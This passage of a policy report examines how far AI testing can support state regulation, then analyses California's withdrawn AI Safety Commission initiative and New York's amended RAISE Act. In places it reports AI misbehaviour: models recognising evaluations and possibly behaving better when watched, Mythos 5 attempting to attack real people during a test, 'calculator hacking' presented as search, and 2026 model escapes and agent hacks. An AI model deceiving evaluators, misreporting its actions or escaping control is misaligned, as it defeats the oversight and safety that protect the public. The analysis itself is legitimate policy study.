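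The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. But the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, The Decoder reported. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It also concluded that the danger was not just hype, because a wide release would probably have forced companies to patch their software much faster to prevent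 a large increase in successful attacks.

These tests gave Anthropic good reason to be cautious, even though nobody could estimate how much damage a public release would have done. A regulator who had tested only the earlier version would have seen a model much like GPT-5.5, and might then have allowed the release of a considerably more dangerous one.

### Models that recognize tests

Test results are only useful if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI also warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

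A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. In the Siren test, the four recent models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, while the two older and worse-behaved models did so in 29 and 36 percent. The researchers don't know whether suspicion or better training explains the recent models' better behavior. Anthropic has also looked for test awareness in models' internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. A regulator would need such an estimate to adjust the results.

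Test awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to safety warnings in a test and in comparable real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57 to 84 percent of test runs, the models mentioned being tested, compared with 5 to 24 percent of real runs.

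The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for those that thought they should resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a correct or incorrect purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The study covered only six models and matched the tests to real cases only roughly. Still, the results mean that a regulator can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks.

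Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they have recognized a test. Bad behavior in tests would then be more informative than good behavior. A model might attack people because it believes they are simulated, but it can be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when it tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

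### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

Testers can measure the limits of a model's abilities only if they have tasks that it can't do. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. In early 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limits of its abilities.

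METR then added harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported that public models could handle some that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The report's title describes their capabilities as "getting harder to measure." METR found that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, so a new test that a regulator commissioned in January could be too easy by summer. AISI has had the same trouble with tests of hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and AISI's existing tests were too easy for them.

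High scores may also exaggerate what a model can do outside a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier and success is harder to judge. This argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on benchmarks alone, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't.

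OpenAI has tried to make tests of behavior more realistic by replaying recent conversations from users who allow this. It removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. Its forecasts typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, but it correctly classified nearly all traditional tests.

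The method still made large errors. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They wrote that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. An outside tester without OpenAI's private data would also make less accurate forecasts than OpenAI. Forecasts from a public collection of conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data.

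### The rule of three

Even a perfectly realistic test has trouble with rare failures, much as a clinical trial can miss a rare side effect. Suppose a model fails at a rate of *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is *(1 − p)^n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly *−p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about *3/n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about *3/n*.

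The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that people use the model 100 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates excluded | Daily failures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| 600,000 | Above 1 in 200,000 | Up to 500 |
| 30 million | Above 1 in 10 million | Up to 10 |

OpenAI reports that its replay method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It adds that a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The formula gives only about a 10 percent chance that such a failure would appear even once in that sample. A large developer might be able to afford 30 million short chat replies, but 30 million agent tasks lasting several hours each would cost far more.

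The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,700 Siren scenarios were independent, a perfect score would show that a model's failure rate is below about 1 in 570. But the scenarios all come from 26 sandboxes, so the true bound would be weaker. If the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, more trials don't help.

Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on dangerous situations. If a model fails only when someone asks about a certain pathogen, and one conversation in 10,000 is about that pathogen, then 3,000 trials on the subject are as informative about that failure as 30 million ordinary conversations. This works only if the testers know which situations are dangerous. The number of trials matters much less in capability tests, because one genuine success proves that a model can do something. Testing is therefore better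 at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### What a regulator could still require

A state could set capability thresholds by specifying a test, a score and a consequence in advance. For example, if a model took over a simulated corporate network in any of ten attempts, the developer could not offer it to the public until outside red-teamers had tested its safeguards. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster. A test on which the best models already score near the maximum would still work, since the regulator needs to know only whether a model has crossed the threshold.

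If the results were unclear, the rule could treat the model as having the ability. Several companies did this voluntarily in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The disadvantage is that developers would have to add expensive protections to some harmless models. Thresholds would also need frequent revision, which would be difficult in California, where agencies have little rulemaking power over frontier AI.

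A second requirement could be for the developer to record which requests its safeguards block, who tried to defeat them, how long that took, and how often they stop legitimate users. The state could also require it to report how often the model recognized that it was being tested and how this changed its behavior. Outside evaluators often look for test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research notes that they currently get this access only when developers volunteer it, but a state could require it.

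The state could also require staged release, in which a developer starts with a small group of users and widens access as evidence comes in. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, when two months passed between the restricted launch of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5 with added safeguards. The state could require the developer to forecast before each stage how often the model will misbehave, as OpenAI has done, and to stop widening access if the actual rate is much higher. A first stage without incidents would be weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because banks and software companies don't use a model as criminals would, but it would still give defenders time to repair their systems. Staging would not prevent danger that arises on the developer's own computers before the first stage, as happened in the 2026 escapes.

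A state could enforce all of these requirements without proving that a model was dangerous. It would only need to show that the developer skipped a required test, tested a different version from the one it released, or widened access before it had the results.

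## The California ballot proposal for an AI Safety Commission

The most detailed state proposal for a regulator that could hold back an AI model came from a private citizen. Alexander Oldham, who lives in the East Bay near San Francisco, filed initiative 25-0034 with California's attorney general on December 1, 2025. An initiative goes on the ballot if enough voters sign a petition, and it becomes law if a majority approves it, without a vote in the legislature.

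Oldham amended the text in January 2026, and some summaries still describe the first version. For example, Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* lists a power to issue "capability licenses." The amended text, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), has no such licenses and relies mainly on yearly certification and advance notice.

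### The commission and the companies it would cover

The California AI Safety Commission would have seven members. The governor would appoint three, subject to Senate confirmation, and the attorney general two. The Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint one each. Members would serve six-year terms and could be removed only for cause, which includes bias in favor of covered companies but not bias against them. People could not serve if they worked for a covered company, had held a senior job at one in the past three years, or had a stake in one worth more than $250,000. Former members could not work for a covered company for five years, which would probably deter some of the best-qualified candidates.

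The Commission would have authority over a company that met three conditions. First, the company would have to do substantial frontier AI research in California, meaning that it has either its main research location or at least 100 people working on frontier AI there. Second, it would have to meet two of six size criteria, such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than $1 billion raised for AI development. Third, it would have to control a system above a capability threshold that the Commission would set by regulation and review every year.

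Until the Commission set that threshold, a system would qualify if it used more than 10^26 operations in training, passed professional exams in at least three fields (such as law, medicine and accounting), or worked alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. The two ability tests partly answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 judged models by their size, because a model trained with less computation could still qualify. Letting the Commission set the threshold also avoids a weakness of SB 53, whose threshold only the legislature can change.

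### Protection plans and yearly certification

Each company would write a protection plan, similar to a safety framework but much broader. The plan would have to explain how the company prevents, reduces or pays for harm in five categories: lost jobs, safety risks, loss of human control over AI, damage to democracy, and dangerous concentration of power. The Commission would certify companies whose plans met "Demonstrated Best Practices" in every category, and companies would have to renew the certificate each year.

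A practice would count as demonstrated if at least one covered company had used it successfully and others of similar size could do the same. The Commission therefore couldn't make companies follow untried rules that its staff had invented, which was Anthropic's main fear about regulators in 2024. The disadvantage is that the standard couldn't rise above the best current practice, so if no developer knew how to control a risk, every developer would meet the standard for it.

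Certification could also reach a deadlock. Suppose one company has the best safeguards against biological weapons, another does the most for workers who lose their jobs, and neither matches the other in its stronger area. If the Commission required both practices, it could certify no company, and without a certified company it couldn't order any delays. It would have to set a lower standard in at least one category to certify anyone.

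### How a capability expansion would be reviewed

A company would have to notify the Commission before a "capability expansion," a change that materially increases the risk of harm in the five categories. The Commission would define the term by regulation, but the interim list includes training or deploying a system with more than 10^26 operations, letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check, weakening existing safeguards, and publishing a model's weights. Because the list covers training, the Commission could review a dangerous model before anyone used it, even inside the company.

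One item on the interim list was already out of date. It refers to a 20 percent improvement on any of four older benchmarks, but a model that scores 84 percent on a test can't improve its score by 20 percent.

Suppose a San Francisco company without a certificate wants to train a large model. On March 1, it files a notice describing the project, the company's own assessment of the possible harms, and what it will do about them. It can't start training until April 15, 45 days later. If the Commission wants to object, it must prepare a harm assessment, send the company a draft, allow 15 days for a reply, and consider that reply before deciding. The draft must reach the company before the end of March, so the staff have less than a month to examine the project.

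To order a delay, the Commission would have to find in writing that:

- the company's protection plan is materially inadequate in at least one category;
- a certified company of comparable scale has shown that better practices are feasible;
- the deficiency creates a material risk of harm; and
- a delay is necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors that protect the public better.

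The order would have to specify what the company must fix, and it could last no more than 180 days, in this case until October 12. If the company said on June 1 that it had fixed the problem, the Commission would have until July 1 to respond. The company could also ask a court for expedited review at any point. The text doesn't provide for renewing an order, so a company willing to wait could apparently go ahead in October without fixing anything. A six-month delay would still be a serious penalty, because at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that competitors' models could handle would roughly triple in that time.

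If the Commission missed its deadline, the expansion would count as approved, and the company could get a Sacramento court to confirm this unless the Commission had a good reason for being late. The Commission would therefore have to act in time to stop an expansion, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

The last two findings weaken the delay power. A careless company could argue that it wasn't getting ahead of anyone if its new model would still trail its competitors'. A certified company would face no ordinary delay, even if tests of its new model had produced alarming results, because the certificate covers the company's plan rather than the model. It would give 14 days' notice and go ahead unless the Commission issued an emergency order. The measure also forbids delay orders that would hold up the whole industry.

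The five categories could produce delays that have little to do with safety. A company with excellent defenses against biological misuse might have to wait because a certified competitor had a better plan for displaced workers.

Two other provisions could make the system more or less strict. A company could skip the notice if it reasonably concluded, in writing, that a change didn't materially increase any risk. The Commission could audit that decision, but a mistake would be a violation only if the company had acted in bad faith. The Commission could also create a "high-risk" class of expansions that required pre-market approval. The ban on delaying the whole industry refers only to delay orders, so a court might have to decide whether it also limited refusals of approval.

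### Emergency orders and penalties

The Commission could issue an emergency order, effective immediately, if it had substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. The order would expire after 14 days unless the Commission held a hearing and extended it for up to 60 days. A company that challenged the order could get a first court hearing within 72 hours.

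Under the interim definition, harm is catastrophic if it involves at least ten deaths, at least 100 people in the hospital, or an infrastructure failure that cuts off essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over a day. The harm must have happened or be imminent. These thresholds are much lower than those in SB 53, which makes sense for an order that lasts two weeks. The measure does not specify what an order may require, but a court could strike down an order broader than the danger called for. A shutdown would probably be allowed if nothing milder would work. Newsom's 2026 plan revisited the shutdown power.

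The fines depend on California-derived revenue, the money a company earns from users and customers in the state.

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Going ahead despite a delay or emergency order | 20% of California-derived revenue during the violation |
| Materially violating a protection plan or the conditions of a certificate | 15% of California-derived revenue during the violation |
| Materially misleading the Commission | 10% of California-derived revenue |
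| Failing to file a required report | $50,000 a day |
| Other violations | $50 million |

A company that earned $5 billion a year from Californians and spent 180 days defying an order could owe about $490 million, far more than SB 53 allows. But a well-funded company with no products on sale would owe nothing for the same conduct, because the 20 percent penalty is based on revenue, even though the company could be large enough for the Commission to regulate.

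Under the measure, a company's executives, directors and owners of more than 5 percent who knowingly authorized a violation, or knowingly failed to prevent one, could each owe up to $1 million per violation and lose their pay for the period. Three kinds of deliberate conduct would be felonies with prison terms of two to six years: defying an emergency order in a way that creates a substantial risk of catastrophic harm, lying to the Commission about a system's capabilities or safety mechanisms, and destroying evidence the Commission had told the company to keep.

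California residents, company employees and public-interest groups could also sue to stop a continuing violation, after giving the company 30 days to correct it. They could recover their legal fees but not damages, so these suits would be another way to enforce the rules before harm occurs. A competitor's employees or a hostile campaign group could sue a company even when the Commission was satisfied, but they would still have to prove a violation.

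### What it would cost

The California Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that running the Commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies would generally cover this through registration fees, penalties and a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of their California-derived revenue, capped at $20 million per company. Two companies paying the maximum charge would cover a budget of $40 million. That is little money for the companies, and it would buy the state more expertise than any existing AI law has given it.

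The office also warned that the measure might lead companies to change their research or investment decisions in California, which would affect state and local tax revenue. It called this uncertain and gave no figure.

### Would the companies leave?

AI companies had given the same warning before. In a letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. It had also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation, according to an anonymous source in Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Senator Wiener replied that his bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A developer that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

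Oldham's measure would cover a company only if it did substantial frontier research in California. A company could avoid coverage by moving its main research site out of the state and keeping fewer than 100 frontier AI staff in California. It could then go on selling to Californians without a certificate or an expansion notice. The staff threshold would also give a company based elsewhere a reason to stop hiring frontier AI staff in San Francisco once it had 99.

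To slow departures from California, the measure would require a company to give 90 days' notice before moving its main research operations, and would let the Commission attach conditions to the move. A separate provision would let the Commission disregard transactions meant to evade the law, but only if the company keeps operations in California.

Oldham probably tied the measure to local research to protect it from the charge that California was regulating other states. Other provisions are similarly cautious. Companies could meet their duties with safeguards that applied only to Californian users, and the Commission could not generally demand changes to training that took place outside California. With these limits, the measure would work well enough for a chatbot's medical advice, but it would do little to stop someone in Nevada from using the unrestricted version of the same model in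 a cyberattack on a Californian hospital.

The evidence on whether AI companies would leave California is mixed. Across all industries, 533 more companies left the state than moved there in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times article *As companies move out of state* (2026), and businesses complain about taxes, housing and energy as well as regulation. But California still attracts AI startups because of its skilled workers, research universities and clusters of related companies.

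The largest AI developers have stayed in California so far. Anthropic was still based in San Francisco when it went public in November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53 (Los Angeles Times, *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on*, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI denied a report that it was discussing a move to escape scrutiny of its plan to become a for-profit company, and Bisnow described OpenAI as one of the state's fastest-growing office tenants. That October it agreed to stay in the state as part of a deal with the attorney general (MLex, *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization*, 2025). By August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

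This record is a reason to discount threats to leave over disclosure laws. It is much weaker evidence about Oldham's measure, because complying with SB 53 costs a large developer very little, whereas a six-month delay could let competitors catch up. Companies with poor safety plans would also gain the most from leaving, since a company that expected to be certified would face only a 14-day notice and have little reason to move.

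The simplest fix would be to cover any large developer that either does research in California or offers its models there, much as New York's law covers models that operate partly in the state. A developer could then avoid coverage only by giving up the California market, although the Commission would still have trouble inspecting work done elsewhere and the legal risks would be greater.

### Why it never reached the ballot

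On February 4, 2026, Oldham got permission to collect signatures. He needed 546,651 by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), but to make the November ballot he would have needed them by about mid-April. California campaigns in 2024 spent an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. At that rate, his campaign would have cost about $8.2 million. He withdrew the proposal three weeks after getting permission, and the state notified county officials on February 26 in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (Hackeling, 2026).

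Oldham had worked for years in his family's small boat-charter business and had never run a campaign. According to SFist (2026), he said he wrote the measure himself with help from chatbots and meant it only to raise awareness. OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother was friends with, and had previously invested with, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI asked the state's Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate.

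Oldham called his stepsister's job a coincidence and said they had not been close for 20 years. Anthropic denied any connection and opposed his proposals. The family tie was a fair reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was behind a measure it opposed. Oldham blamed his withdrawal on "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI."

Californians therefore never voted on the design, and no signature drive tested public support for it. Even a popular version would need a wealthy backer. CalMatters notes that companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million on one California ballot measure in 2020, and AI developers could afford to spend as much to defeat a measure they opposed.

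## New York's AI office in the Department of Financial Services

New York has enacted a law creating a public office to supervise frontier AI developers, something Oldham only proposed for California. The office is much weaker than the commission he proposed. It collects information and can demand more, but it can't delay a model or shut one down. The first version of New York's law would have banned the release of models that posed too great a risk, but it would have left enforcement to the attorney general and created no office.

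### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 amendments

The state senate passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 19. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* explains that, by long-standing agreement, New York's legislature usually waits for the governor to ask for a bill before sending it. A governor who dislikes a bill therefore has months to bargain over it.

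Hochul agreed to sign the 2025 bill if the legislature then changed it. In her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with one modeled on California's SB 53. The senate passed the act 58 to 1 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

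| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a risky model | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban; the developer must follow its own framework |
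| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Included a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events involving death, injury or catastrophe |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
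| Injunctions | Available for any violation of the safety duties | Not mentioned |

The 2025 bill was based on spending and would have applied in full to a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale. The amended act uses revenue instead, so such a laboratory has only the basic reporting duties.

### The deployment ban and what replaced it

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) forbade large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm counted only if the model caused or materially enabled it, either through a weapon of mass destruction or by committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

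The attorney general could have sought a fine or an injunction without waiting for an injury. The bill was stronger in this respect than the final text of SB 1047, which allowed fines for breaking the safety duties only after harm or when danger was imminent. "Deploy" also included most of a developer's own use of its model, other than for development and testing, so a company could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only internally.

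Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can take over a corporate network and that the model's safeguards fail within minutes, but the developer releases it anyway. Under the 2025 bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release and fine the developer up to $10 million. Under the amended act, the attorney general would have to start with the developer's own framework. If the developer had promised not to release such a model without better safeguards, it could owe up to $1 million for a first violation. If it had made no such promise, the act would allow the release as long as the developer published an honest summary of its risk assessments.

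The framework must describe how the developer considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the act doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A trace of the old rule remains in the act's nonbinding opening findings, where the legislature expresses hope that developers will take "due care" in proportion to the risks.

One weakness of the ban was that the bill never defined "unreasonable risk." A careful developer and a careful judge could easily have disagreed about what counted, because current tests can prove so little. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the ban gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the attorney general's power, since a court would have had the final say. Legislators could have listed factors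 for courts to weigh, as SB 1047 did, but they dropped the ban instead.

The amended act no longer provides for injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other laws. One of these, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. That might work against a developer that kept ignoring its own framework, but it would not stop a dangerous release that broke no law.

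### What the office collects

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Hochul proposed it in January 2026 as a central authority for digital safety, including social media and chatbots. It will start with large frontier developers, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

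From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Unlike a licensing body, the office has no power under the act to reject a statement because the company's models are dangerous.

The quarterly risk summaries are more useful. Each large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Under the Department's guidance, the summaries are due 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. They could alert the state to danger from a model the public has never seen. But the developer writes them, and a short summary can leave out details an expert would need to judge the quality of the tests.

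All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can send reports too, though the office doesn't have to review those.

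Large developers pay for all of the office's work. The state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If eight companies split that cost equally, each would pay $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

Starting in 2028, the office must publish a yearly report of its findings and send it to the governor and legislative leaders. The report will include any recommended changes to the law and anonymized information about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, the office may find it hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing whose model was involved.

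### Who can sue or fine

The act's text, as published by the New York State Senate, gives nearly all the power to punish violations to the attorney general and caps the fine a court can impose for a first violation at $1 million. Two summaries describe a larger enforcement role for the Department. DWT credits it with broad enforcement authority and describes fines "starting at $1 million." A press release on the Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* page also gives the new office the job of enforcing the law.

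| Who acts | Against what conduct | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, by suing in court | A large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for each later one |
| The office, after notice and a hearing | A company has no current disclosure statement, files false information in one, or doesn't pay its share of costs | $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected statement, plus any unpaid share |
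| Private citizens | No right to sue under the act | None |

The office can pass a suspicious report to the attorney general, but it can't fine a developer for hiding an incident. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the act contains no fine for those that don't. A large company that refused to register would owe the office $365,000 a year, a trivial sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against such a company, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

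On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, and named Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her Economic Justice Division, to lead it, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), and it was still hiring lawyers in late November. James has also invited AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. These tips may matter more than developers' filings, because a developer that breaks its framework is unlikely to report the violation in a quarterly summary.

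### How far the office's rules could go

The act gives examples of extra reporting rules the office may consider, such as requiring more information after an incident or having developers send their frameworks directly to the office. All of the examples concern information rather than safety standards, such as a compulsory test or a maximum level of risk.

The Department has a history of writing demanding technical rules. It has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade and tightened its requirements in stages between 2023 and 2025. According to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), companies first had to report ransom payments to hackers, then meet stricter encryption rules, and finally require more than a password from everyone who logs in. The largest companies had extra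 duties.

The BitLicense, the Department's license for virtual-currency firms, is an even bolder precedent. In 2015 the Department used a regulation, rather than a new statute, to create a complete licensing system for companies that deal in currencies such as Bitcoin. A pending bill would put a licensing system into statute, according to BillTrack50's *A08813*. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, also sponsored the RAISE Act.

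Both precedents rest on the Department's broad power over financial companies, whereas the AI office can only carry out a transparency law. A developer could make two strong arguments against a rule that went further. The first is that the legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments and then removed it, so an agency can't bring it back. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions written by a state health council, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on restrictions themselves. The second is that breaking a safety standard set by the office isn't among the violations the attorney general can punish.

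The office could still influence safety through disclosure. Frameworks must already describe in detail how a developer sets its danger thresholds. A rule could require each framework to name the tests, the scores that count as dangerous, and what the company will do if a model reaches them. Each company would choose its own scores, so a careless company could set lax ones. But anyone could compare them with competitors' scores, and the attorney general could sue if the company ignored them. The act allows reporting requirements like this, and the rule would remove much of the vagueness that makes company thresholds hard to enforce. The office has issued guidance on filing but does not appear to have proposed any regulations yet.

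Critics of the BitLicense complain mainly about delay. Coinbase, one of the largest American exchanges, got its license in January 2017, about a year and a half after the rule took effect, and another exchange, Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply. Companies that were already operating could continue while the Department considered their applications, so the wait was worst for newcomers. Most AI models would become obsolete during an 18-month wait. The AI office can't cause such delays because a developer only has to file a form and pay. If New York ever gave the office power to approve models, the delays under the BitLicense would be a good reason to set a strict deadline.

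### Can a state find the experts?

Critics of SB 1047 doubted that a state agency could understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it. New York's office is the first practical test of this objection, and it has started slowly. The Department was already advertising for a deputy director in February 2026, but Governor Hochul did not announce the choice until September 21, little more than three months before the law takes effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, and he was the office's first full-time employee (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

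In August the Department advertised two jobs under him. One, described in *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2026), pays $127,507 to $160,911 a year, plus $4,000 in the New York City area. Candidates need ten years of relevant experience, including three in roles involving AI, though degrees can replace some of this. The assistant director will manage the office's "AI experts," so the state plans to hire specialists. But leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, and the Department doesn't sponsor employment visas, which rules out many foreign AI researchers.

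The state hasn't announced how large the office will be. If half of the $10.4 million went to staff who cost $250,000 each, including benefits, the office could employ about 20 people. That would be enough to closely read the filings of fewer than ten large developers, but not to run a testing program like the one at the UK's AI Security Institute.

New York is borrowing experts from its universities. On November 10, 2026, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who leads research at Columbia University. The center will use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium backed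 by about $500 million in public and private money, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). The center will also help the Department of Financial Services' AI office review developers' frameworks. It started with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*.

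This is a good reply to the claim that a state can't find qualified people, because academics who would never take a civil service job may be glad to advise the state. Access may be a larger obstacle. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to let anyone test an unreleased model, so the center will have to rely on their cooperation or wait until the model is public. The office must also restrict the confidential risk summaries to authorized personnel, so it would have to work out which professors could see them.

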